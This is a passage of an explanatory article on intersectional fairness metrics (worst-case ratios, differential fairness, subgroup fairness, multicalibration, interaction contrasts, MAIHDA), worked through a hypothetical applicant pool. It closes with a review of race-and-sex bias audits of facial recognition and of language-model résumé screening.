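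The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the software that UK police use to search a national database for an unknown person's face. The laboratory ran searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was a false positive. At one setting of the match threshold, 9.9% of searches for Black women produced a false positive, compared with 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and none for white men. The single-axis rates of 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people understated the rate for Black women. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

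The gaps also depended heavily on the match threshold. A stricter threshold produced no false positives for anyone, but the software then found only 91.9% of true matches, down from 99.0%. With a looser one, the false-positive rate was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men. The people at risk are those already in the database, because a search may wrongly present them to the police as possible suspects. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a different algorithm that it describes as having "no statistically significant" bias.

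### Worst-case comparison

With four subgroups an auditor can simply read the table, but with dozens it helps to have a single number. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, propose the simplest one. The auditor calculates a chosen metric m for every subgroup and divides the lowest value by the highest:

min m(g) ÷ max m(g), over all subgroups g.

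If m is the selection rate, the applicant pool scores 40 ÷ 55 = 0.727, which is 0.273 short of equality, so no subgroup's rate is less than 72.7% of any other's. The same limit applies to women and men as a whole, because a large group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates.

Researchers call this family of measures minimax or max-min fairness. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who would allow inequalities but make the worst-off group as well off as possible. A ratio can improve without any gain for that group. If the tool cut the rates for white women and Black men from 55% to 50%, the ratio would rise to 0.8 and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule, but it would select no more Black women than before.

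The ratio can also change greatly depending on whether the auditor counts errors or successes. Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Among students who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.2% of Asian women and 6.5% of Black men. The ratio of these error rates is 0.037, which looks like a severe disparity. The corresponding success rates are 99.8% and 93.5%, and their ratio is 0.937, which looks close to parity. Both ratios describe the same predictions, so neither is very informative without the underlying rates.

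Another weakness is that the metric uses only the highest and lowest selection rates. The applicant pool would still score 0.727 if the tool selected white men and Black men at 40% too, although three times as many people would then face the lowest rate. The 2023 survey describes an alternative, probabilistic fairness, which estimates the share of the population facing a gap above some tolerance.

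### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, extend the four-fifths rule to every subgroup and every possible outcome, rejection included. A system is ε-differentially fair if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | g) ÷ P(Ŷ = y | h) ≤ e^ε, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups g and h.

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups, and 0 means perfect equality. In the applicant pool, the largest ratio for selection is 55 ÷ 40, whose logarithm is 0.318. The largest ratio for rejection is 60 ÷ 45, whose logarithm is 0.288. ε is the larger of the two logarithms, about 0.32. A selection ratio of exactly 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223, so the tool also fails by this standard.

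Including rejections matters most when a system approves nearly everyone. Suppose a lender approves 99% of one subgroup and 95% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the lender rejects the second subgroup five times as often. Differential fairness reflects this fivefold difference, with an ε of 1.61.

Foulds and colleagues prove that a limit on ε for the full combinations also holds for each attribute alone and for any smaller set of attributes. The proof again relies on averages, because the rate for women must lie between the rates for white women and Black women. In the applicant pool, ε is 0.10 by sex alone and 0.10 by race alone, both below 0.32. A limit that holds for each attribute alone may not hold for the combinations, as the gerrymandering example shows. Because limits on the full combinations also cover the partial ones, an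 auditor with ten attributes of two values each has 1,024 groups to check instead of 59,048.

An ε of 0.32 means that, however one values the outcomes, the best-treated subgroup's expected benefit is at most 1.375 times that of the worst-treated. It also limits how much an outsider can infer about a person's race and sex from the tool's decision. Foulds and colleagues borrowed the form of the definition from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data.

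Developers can train a system to keep ε low, with mixed results. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues reduced ε from 0.90 to 0.21, while accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 68.6%. In predicting income from census data, they reduced ε only from 2.1 to 1.6, while accuracy fell by nearly three points. With an ε of 1.6, one subgroup can still be about five times as likely as another to receive a given prediction.

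### Subgroup fairness and the weight of small groups

Kearns and colleagues measure each subgroup against the whole population and multiply the gap by the subgroup's size. A system satisfies their definition, known as subgroup fairness, if

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ, for every group g in a chosen collection.

Here P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. The tool selects 50% of all applicants and 40% of Black women, who are a quarter of the pool, so their score is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. At the overall rate, the tool would have selected 25 more Black women, which is 2.5% of the 1,000 applicants. White women and Black men score 0.0125 each, and white men score zero.

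Now suppose that Black women are only 4% of the pool and the other three subgroups share the rest equally, with every subgroup's selection rate unchanged. The overall rate rises to 52.8%, so Black women are 12.8 points below it, but their score falls to 0.04 × 0.128, or about 0.005. White men now have the highest score, about 0.009, because they are a large group slightly below the average. An auditor looking for the highest score would report white men and overlook Black women, who have the lowest selection rate by far. The worst-case ratio and ε would not change.

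Kearns and colleagues include the weight because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Foulds and colleagues object that it reduces the protection of minorities, whom discrimination often affects most. The guarantee is weak for small groups. If the overall selection rate is 50% and γ is 0.025, a group that makes up less than 5% of the pool could have a selection rate of zero without breaching the limit.

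The disagreement is partly about what the weighted score is for. The score is a reasonable estimate of how many people a disparity affects, but a poor estimate of how badly it affects each of them. Small subgroups are hard to measure reliably, but weighting by size fails to distinguish a small group with a severe disadvantage from a group too small to measure. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing each subgroup's size and gap separately.

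### Finding the worst subgroup

Subgroup fairness also requires deciding which collection of groups to consider. The collection cannot include every possible set of people, because any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. The rule can be any combination of values, such as "Black and female and over 60", or a weighted points system that includes everyone above a certain total.

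Their auditing method turns the search into a prediction problem:

1. The auditor collects each person's protected attributes and the system's decision. The system's other inputs are not necessary.
2. The auditor trains a second, simple model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone.
3. If the model does clearly better than guessing, the people for whom it predicts rejection form a group with an unusual selection rate, or else the people for whom it predicts selection do. The auditor reports that group as evidence of unfairness.
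4. If no model of the permitted kind does better than guessing, no group in the collection has a large score.

In the original applicant pool, guessing is right half the time. A model that used only sex would be right 52.5% of the time, while a model that predicts rejection for Black women and selection for everyone else is right 55% of the time. Kearns and colleagues show that, when the overall selection rate is one half, this 5-point gain over guessing means some group must have a score of at least half the gain, or 0.025, which is the score for Black women.

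Checking every group is easy with two attributes, but each additional two-valued attribute triples the number of possible groups, because a rule can require one value, require the other, or leave the attribute out. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion groups. In the gerrymandering example, neither sex nor race shows any gap on its own, so an auditor can't narrow the search by starting with the attribute that shows the largest gap and subdividing from there.

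Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as agnostic learning, the well-studied problem of finding the best-fitting rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve it for all data sets in a time that grows only moderately with the number of attributes. This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to audit and train models on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes. Anyone can check a badly treated group that such a method finds, but a method without a guarantee may miss one, so it is more useful for proving unfairness than for ruling it out.

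*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with an exact search. Mixed-integer optimization solves problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here the unknowns are yes-or-no choices about whether to include each attribute value in the group's description. The software excludes large batches of candidates by proving that none can beat the best group found so far, and if it finishes, the answer is certain. This can still take impractically long, although Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that such software has become about 22% more efficient each year, not counting faster hardware.

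They also prove that the group with the highest subgroup-fairness score is always the one whose share of selected people differs most from its share of rejected people. In the original pool, Black women are 20% of the selected applicants and 30% of the rejected ones. This ten-point difference is probably easier to explain to a manager or a judge than a score of 0.025.

The same search can guide training. Each time the software proposes a model, it looks for the worst-treated group, adds a rule against that disparity and tries again. Fewer than ten rules were often enough, out of an enormous number of possible ones. However, the method needs a measure that can be expressed in linear equations, and ratios such as ε cannot be. The exact search therefore uses the size-weighted scores, so a small group with a very low selection rate can remain within the limit.

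### Multicalibration

The measures so far concern decisions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend calibration, which concerns the accuracy of scores. A system is multicalibrated if, for every group g in a large collection and every score s,

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. The scores must therefore be calibrated for Black women, for example, and not just for women or Black people as a whole.

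Ordinary calibration allows a crude kind of discrimination. Suppose half the members of a minority would repay a loan with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A lender that gives them all a score of 0.5 is calibrated for the minority as a whole. If it lends only to people who score 0.6 or more, it rejects all of them, including those likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if a simple rule can identify the likely repayers from the available data. The rule may use any information, such as income or years in a job, so the groups need not depend on protected attributes.

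To build such a system, the developer starts with any set of scores, searches for a group whose outcomes do not match its scores, corrects those scores and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this process can improve any model without making it less accurate overall. This is a considerable advantage over requiring equal selection rates, which often reduces accuracy. Finding a mismatched group is as hard as agnostic learning, so the computational problem is the same as for subgroup fairness.

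Multicalibration cannot be measured for the applicant pool, because the data contain decisions but no scores or later job performance. A multicalibrated tool could produce the same selection rates if the recorded performance of past employees differed between the subgroups in the same way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address only discrimination that arises while a system learns from data, not bias already in the data. If supervisors had underrated Black women for years, a multicalibrated tool would accurately predict those unfair ratings.

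### Mutual information

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use a quantity from information theory. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) × log [P(a, ŷ) ÷ (P(a) × P(ŷ))],

where A is the full combination of a person's protected attributes and the sum covers every combination a and every decision ŷ. It is zero only if the decisions are statistically independent of the attributes, which means that every subgroup has the same selection rate. With natural logarithms, the applicant pool scores 0.0075, compared with 0.00125 for sex alone or race alone.

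The formula's main advantage is flexibility. It works for decisions with more than two outcomes, such as reject, waitlist and interview, and a developer can replace the decision with errors to test for equal error rates. Every subgroup contributes to the total, not just the two extremes. But the total does not show which subgroup fares worst, and each subgroup's contribution depends on its size. Monnier and colleagues also warn that values for different kinds of fairness are not directly comparable.

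The size of the subgroup has a different effect on each measure:

| Measure | Value at equality | Sex or race alone | Four equal subgroups | Black women 4% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 1 | 0.905 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Subgroup fairness, highest score | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.009 (white men) |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.0075 | 0.0024 |

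### Gaps without causes

Like the single-axis metrics, these measures do not identify the cause of a gap. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure, with the example of a university that admits fewer women than men. The gap may arise because more women apply to the departments that reject most people, even though each department admits both at the same rate. For such cases they propose calculating ε within each department. The auditor then has to judge whether the choice of department is a legitimate explanation. If women avoid some departments because they expect to be unwelcome there, a comparison within departments leaves out part of the harm.

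Foulds and colleagues defend equal rates by assuming that people's underlying potential does not differ much between groups, so that differences in test scores or work history mostly reflect earlier disadvantage. That assumption may well be true in a given setting, but ε is not evidence for it. Kanubala and Valera also found that the measures respond more to additive disadvantage than to interaction, which makes them a poor guide to whether Black women face disadvantage beyond the separate effects of race and sex.

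Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, much as Kong does, that work on narrowly defined subgroups risks neglecting the structural inequalities underlying the measured disparities. A developer could adjust the invented tool until it selected all four subgroups at the same rate. But if Black women had scored lower because other employers had refused them relevant experience, the adjustment would not stop those employers from continuing to do so.

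## Testing whether combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of its parts

An auditor can calculate the interaction contrast to find out whether Black women's low selection rate reflects only the separate penalties for race and sex, or also an additional penalty for the combination.

### The interaction contrast

If p is a subgroup's selection rate, the contrast is

Δ = p(Black women) − p(white women) − p(Black men) + p(white men).

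In the original applicant pool, the tool selects 50% of white men, 55% of white women and 55% of Black men. If the effects of race and gender simply added up, it would select 60% of Black women. It selects 40%, which is 20 percentage points lower (40 − 55 − 55 + 50 = −20). With 250 Black women in the pool, that means 50 fewer are selected.

The contrast is harder to estimate than a single-axis gap because it depends on four rates, each from a quarter of the applicants. With 250 people in each subgroup, its margin of error is about ±12 points, compared with about ±6 for the gap between men and women. The contrast of −20 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. However, an auditor needs about four times as many applicants to measure an interaction as precisely as a single-axis gap.

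### Disadvantage that only adds up

Suppose another tool screens a pool of the same size and make-up, and selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women. Being a woman lowers the selection rate by ten percentage points for both white and Black applicants, and being Black lowers it by ten points for both men and women. The contrast is 40 − 50 − 50 + 60 = 0.

| | Original pool | Additive pool |
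|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 60% |
| White women | 55% | 50% |
| Black men | 55% | 50% |
| Black women | 40% | 40% |
| Impact ratio by sex, and by race | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Subgroup fairness, highest score | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Interaction contrast | −20 points | 0 |

Kearns's subgroup-fairness score is the same in both pools, and the worst-case ratio and ε are worse in the additive pool, which has no interaction. A bad score on these measures is therefore not evidence of interaction.

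The additive pool also passes the four-fifths rule on both axes, with a ratio of 0.818, although Black women's rate is two thirds of white men's. A single-axis audit can therefore miss a serious disadvantage even when race and sex do not interact. This is a good reason to examine subgroups, whether or not the auditor is interested in interaction.

An auditor can adapt mutual information to distinguish the pools by subtracting the scores for sex alone and race alone from the score for the combination. This leaves about 0.005 in the original pool and almost nothing in the additive one. The subtraction works because race and sex are unrelated in both pools. In a real pool where, say, most of the Black applicants were women, the remainder would also reflect the correlation between race and sex.

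### Differences, ratios and odds

Whether two effects "add up" depends on the scale. Suppose a tool selects 80% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women. There are at least three ways to predict the rate for Black women from the other three:

| Scale | Predicted rate for Black women | Actual rate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 80 − 40 − 40 = 0% | 20% | +20 points |
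| Ratios | 80 × ½ × ½ = 20% | 20% | None |
| Odds | 4 × ⅙ × ⅙ = 1/9, which is 10% | 20% | Odds 2.25 times the prediction |

Whether combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of its parts can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a tool accepts 80% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women. On the scale of differences, Black women do much better than expected, because subtracting 40 points for each attribute predicts that the tool accepts none of them. On the scale of ratios, they do exactly as expected, because each attribute halves an applicant's chances. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds and predicts 10%. The ratio scale also gives a different result if it uses rejections instead of acceptances. White women and Black men are three times as likely as white men to be rejected, so multiplying the rejection ratios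 predicts an impossible 180% rejection rate for Black women.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Differences are useful for counting how many people lose out, while ratios match the four-fifths rule. But an auditor who tries several scales and reports the most striking result can find an interaction in almost any data, so it is better to choose the scale before seeing the results.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes. In the original pool, Black men do better than white men but Black women do worse than white women. Because race has opposite effects for men and women, no such change can make the effects equal. Statisticians call this a crossover, and it is much stronger evidence of an interaction than a contrast that disappears when the auditor switches from differences to ratios.

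The choice of scale also matters when an employer or lender applies a cut-off to a tool's scores. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points for being a woman and 10 for belonging to a minority religion, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. Four applicants, one from each combination of sex and religion, would each score 75 without deductions. The man of the majority religion keeps his 75, the two applicants with one deduction each get 65, and the woman of the minority religion gets 55. The penalties add up exactly in the scores, but she is the only one rejected, so the contrast in approval rates is −100 percentage points. A lawyer with the scores could bring two ordinary complaints, one about sex and one about religion, but with only the decisions the case would look like purely intersectional discrimination. Auditors who have both the scores and the decisions should therefore test both.

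### Kanubala and Valera's experiment

Kanubala and Valera tested whether existing fairness measures detect interaction. They define three effects. The effect of sex is the selection rate for all women minus the rate for all men. The effect of race is the rate for all Black people minus the rate for all white people. The interaction is the contrast Δ. They then generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, one for each kind of discrimination in their scheme:

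| Dataset | Effects present, by definition | Coefficients for sex, race and the combination |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single-axis | Sex or race | 2.00, 0, 0 |
| Multiple | Sex and race | 0.85, 0.90, 0 |
| Intersectional | Interaction only | 0, 0, 2.00 |
| Compounded | Sex, race and interaction | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 |

The coefficients control how strongly each attribute affects the loan decision. Each applicant's sex and race were drawn at random with even odds, and a chain of equations then generated their education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions: a version of the worst-case ratio, two measures related to differential fairness, and subgroup fairness. They also trained a logistic regression on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight measures to its predictions for the remaining quarter.

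All four measures were near zero for the unbiased data and rose across the single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded datasets, in that order. Kanubala and Valera conclude from this order that the measures respond more to additive disadvantage. Every measure also rose when they strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction alone. The trained models often showed larger disparities than the data, especially where the bias was additive.

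The definition of intersectional discrimination is a problem, because it requires no overall gap by sex and no overall gap by race. With four subgroups of equal size, these two conditions are

p(Black women) + p(white women) = p(Black men) + p(white men), and

p(Black women) + p(Black men) = p(white women) + p(white men).

Adding the equations and canceling gives p(Black women) = p(white men). On this definition, a tool can discriminate intersectionally against Black women only if it selects white men at the same low rate. The gerrymandering example, in which a tool selects only Black men and white women, meets the definition, but *DeGraffenreid* does not. In a mild version of that case, an employer selects 60% of white men, white women and Black men but 40% of Black women. Only Black women are selected less often, but their low rate reduces the averages for women and for Black people by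 ten points each. Under Kanubala and Valera's definitions, this would be compounded discrimination. So would *Parris*, even though they call it a clear example of the intersectional type.

The definition works better if it measures each single effect at the other attribute's reference value. The effect of sex is then the gap between white women and white men, and the effect of race is the gap between Black men and white men. In the *DeGraffenreid* pattern, both effects are zero and the contrast is −20. Kanubala and Valera's intersectional dataset seems to follow this reading, because its only coefficient applies to Black women alone. That coefficient would also shift the averages for women and for Black people, which would break the written definition. Awkwardly, the revised reading makes white women the measure of sex discrimination and Black men the measure of race discrimination, a habit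 Crenshaw criticized in courts. Here, however, the comparison is used to detect the harm to Black women that the courts' approach leaves out.

The ranking of the datasets is also weak evidence, because the discrimination in them is not of equal size. The combination coefficient of 2.00 affects only Black women, a quarter of the applicants. In the multiple dataset, the coefficients for Black women sum to 1.75, but white women and Black men face a penalty too. Nothing in the design makes the resulting gaps comparable. The two invented cases in which white men's rate is 60% and Black women's is 40% allow a fairer comparison:

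| | Additive pool (60, 50, 50, 40) | *DeGraffenreid* pattern (60, 60, 60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −20 points |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subgroup fairness, highest score | 0.025 | 0.0375 |

When the gap is held constant, the worst-case ratio and ε are identical, and subgroup fairness is more sensitive to the interaction. This reverses Kanubala and Valera's ranking.

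Kanubala and Valera's charts also rescale each measure so that its lowest value across the datasets becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the unbiased dataset has the lowest value, it is shown as 0, however large the original value was. They also generated each dataset once, with a single random seed, and the charts give no margin of error. This is probably a smaller problem than the rescaling, because chance moves the rate for a subgroup of about 2,500 people by only a percentage point or so. But without the original values, a reader cannot tell whether the differences between datasets are larger than that.

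The narrower finding still holds that the measures rise with either kind of disadvantage, so a high score does not identify which kind is present. The arithmetic of the two pools supports the same conclusion without a simulation. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate the direct, indirect and interaction effects of each attribute. To use them, an auditor would have to know or assume how race and sex affect things like education and income.

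### False alarms in audits of language models

Many audits of language models use a simpler test, calling a combination of attributes intersectional if it fares worse than each attribute alone. Black women in the additive pool meet this condition, at 40% compared with 45% for both women overall and Black applicants overall, even though race and gender do not interact in that pool.

When a model's answers cover several traits, an audit can easily mistake two effects that only add up for an intersectional effect. Suppose a model rates women three points above the reference on anxiety and Muslims four points above it on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference by Pythagoras, which is further than either a woman or a Muslim. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) give this example in *LLM GerryMandering* and measure how often such false alarms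 occur.

Researchers had 13 open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. The personas varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The researchers then looked for interactions in 738 pairs of characteristics, such as "transgender" and "queer", that at least 50 personas shared. To test their methods, they built 150 datasets from real answers, keeping the separate effect of each characteristic but removing every interaction. The usual test still flagged at least one pair in every dataset, and an average of about 66.

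Part of the fault lies in how auditors check for chance. They commonly shuffle the identity labels among the personas and see whether the real gap is larger than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the separate effects along with any interaction, so a significant result means only that identity matters in some way. Rahul and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Fit a model that adds up the separate effects of all six attributes, and use it to predict each persona's ratings.
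2. For each pair of characteristics, measure how far the average ratings are from the prediction.
3. Build 2,000 comparison datasets by keeping the predictions and randomly reversing the sign of each persona's leftover difference. This cancels any interaction but keeps the separate effects.
4. Put the distances on a common scale that allows for group size, and record the largest one in each comparison dataset. Flag a real pair only if its distance exceeds 95% of these maximums.

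This procedure flagged only 0.09 false pairs per dataset. When the team planted interactions of known size, it found 84% of them, while the usual test found 32% even with the improved check for chance. It did less well when answers were rounded to a four- or five-point scale, flagging at least one pair in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction. Rounding can itself create interactions, for much the same reason that the lender's cut-off can.

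On the models' real answers, the new procedure flagged 3.0% of the pairs and the usual test flagged 7.1%, with an overlap of only about nine pairs per model. The most consistent interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. For example, the models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the two labels separately would predict. The effects were small. In a typical model, the interaction lowered the anxiety score by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 21. The anxiety effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the team reworded the prompts, and only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared with a new sample of personas.

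Rahul and colleagues also varied only two labels in each of a set of personas, producing four versions of each. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 open models. The main test had missed this interaction because too few personas shared the relevant labels. Auditors studying small groups will usually do better if they can create test cases this way than if they search existing data.

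### Multilevel models

Epidemiologists often study many subgroups at once using MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. "Discriminatory accuracy" is a statistical term for how well a person's subgroup predicts their outcome. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022) explains that the method treats subgroups as contexts that people belong to, the way education researchers treat schools.

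The analyst fits two regressions. The first divides the variation in outcomes into a part between subgroups and a part within them. The second adds the separate effects of race, sex and any other attributes, and the variation that remains between subgroups is the interaction. In the original applicant pool, two thirds of the variance between the four subgroup rates is interaction, and in the additive pool none is. Four subgroups are too few for MAIHDA in practice, but the division of the variance works the same way. The method also pulls the estimates for small subgroups toward the prediction, so a few unusual results in a group of a dozen people have little influence.

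This caution should reduce false positives. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) describes a 2019 simulation by Bell and colleagues in which MAIHDA produced fewer false positives than an ordinary regression with a separate term for every combination. In another simulation, with 100,000 people and more than 3,000 in each subgroup, both methods were highly accurate.

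Rahul and colleagues tried MAIHDA on language-model answers, with less encouraging results. It flagged at least one pair in 97% of 30 datasets of rounded answers with no planted interaction. When they planted interactions, it found 76% of them, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were correct. The comparison puts MAIHDA at a disadvantage because it is not designed to prevent every false alarm among 738 pairs, and a few of the alarms may reflect real effects of rounding. On the models' actual answers, its results matched the new procedure's for the three most consistent pairs in at least 12 of the 13 open models. MAIHDA seems more useful for estimating how much of the variation between subgroups is interaction than for identifying the subgroups responsible.

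### Race and sex in résumé screening

Researchers looking for interactions between race and sex in language models have focused most on hiring. Their audits usually vary only the name on a résumé. A name can also suggest class, age or region, so the effect is not due to race and sex alone.

In an early example, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) treated screening as a search problem in which three models ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description. They varied the names on more than 550 real résumés (University of Washington, 2024). The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6% (Brookings, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). They also generally preferred men. Wilson told Science News Explores that Black men did worst,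 although these two patterns might lead one to expect that Black women would (*AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*). In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test.

This pattern is a crossover, since being male seems to have helped white applicants and hurt Black ones. But the percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they cannot be used to calculate the contrast. The models are also old, and ranking documents by similarity is a different task from asking a chatbot to judge a candidate.

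In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and asked five models to score them from 0 to 100. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five scored women higher than men and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

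The contrast is 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = +0.459. If the effects of race and sex had simply added together, Black women would have scored slightly below white men, but they scored 0.379 points higher. This is another crossover, because a Black-sounding name lowered men's scores and raised women's. The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they affect who passes a cut-off. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black women's chance of passing was 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's was 1.4 points lower. If about 35% of white men passed, Black men's pass rate would be roughly 0.92 of Black women's, so GPT-3.5 Turbo would pass the four-fifths rule for all four subgroups.

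Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited the free versions of eight AI platforms, 13 models in all, as a hiring manager might use them. Each model rated three résumés, one each for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, under Black, Hispanic and white names of both sexes and with the name removed. Webster's results give the following contrasts for Black and white applicants, alongside the one for An and colleagues:

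| Model and résumé | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, all (An and colleagues) | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, human resources | −14.9 | −5.4 | −5.3 | −6.0 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human resources | −1.6 | +1.8 | −6.4 | +2.0 | +5.0 |
| Grok 3, human resources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-3.5 scores are relative to white men and the others are relative to the résumé without a name, but this doesn't affect the contrast because the baseline cancels out.

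The two Gemini models were given the same résumé, but their contrasts have opposite signs. The −10.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash arises because the model marked down white men far more than anyone else, not because of extra harm to Black women. A low score for white men lowers the contrast just as a low score for Black women does, so the contrast needs to be read alongside the four figures used to calculate it.

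Webster reports a statistically significant interaction between race and sex for both Gemini models on this résumé. But there were 39 combinations of model and résumé, so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and Webster treats these results as exploratory.

Grok 3's zeros have a different cause, because it gives nearly everyone the same high mark. In a second experiment, Webster had the models rate each résumé against the wrong jobs as well as the right one. For the human-resources job, Grok 3 gave 92 to the human-resources résumé, 92 to the fraud résumé and 89 to the finance résumé. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. Scoring like Grok 3's produces no gaps or interactions, but it is useless for screening. An audit should check that a tool can tell a suitable candidate from an unsuitable one before treating equal scores as a sign of fairness.

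*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent audit, used about 6,000 real US job postings and asked 14 models whether to call back each invented candidate, yes or no. The test of race used 24,024 pairs of profiles per model, and the profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women and two showed no clear gap.

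Most of these gaps are far too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, which called back only about 25% of candidates and favored women by 5.8 percentage points, giving men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal in the direction of bias between generations of models, perhaps because developers changed how they train models after the initial learning from text. The later results are fairly consistent across many developers, but the earlier result comes from only one model. Gao and colleagues also tested four versions of a candidate for each job, one for each combination of race and sex, but reported only the gap by race and the gap by sex. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, showed no clear gap by race or sex, which is compatible with equal treatment but also with favoring Black men and white women over Black women and white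 men.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports the one clear test that found no interaction. They studied how the wording of job advertisements affects six small open models. Advertisements that stressed "cultural fit" and tradition lowered scores for all racial groups, most of all for Black people. Across four racial groups and two sexes, they found no significant interaction between race and sex with either this wording (p = 0.21) or inclusive wording (p = 0.62).

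In this test, however, the models played job seekers of a given race and sex and rated their interest in the job from 1 to 10, rather than screening applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied race and sex separately in the experiments where the models acted as recruiters, so those experiments could not reveal an interaction. They also pooled the six models, which could hide interactions in opposite directions like those of the two Gemini models. They attribute the difference from earlier audits to having chosen the wording for its racial associations, which may have left sex with little influence.

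### What the conflicting results support

Differences between older and newer models don't fully explain the disagreement, because audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo also conflict. An and colleagues found that it favored women, and Gao and colleagues found that it favored men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two other résumé audits of a single version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none. Differences in the task may explain part of the disagreement. An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to 91% of candidates. When a model accepts nearly everyone, only the weakest applications can reveal a difference, and the model may treat names differently in those applications than in mid-range ones.

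These results do not support a general claim that language models penalize Black women more than race and sex separately would predict. In the best evidence of an interaction, from An and colleagues, Black women gained and Black men lost. Black men also fared worst in Wilson and Caliskan's older results. An audit of 11 models, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities than for white men, and this held when the researchers changed the prompt. That result is consistent with An and colleagues' findings for women but not for Black men.

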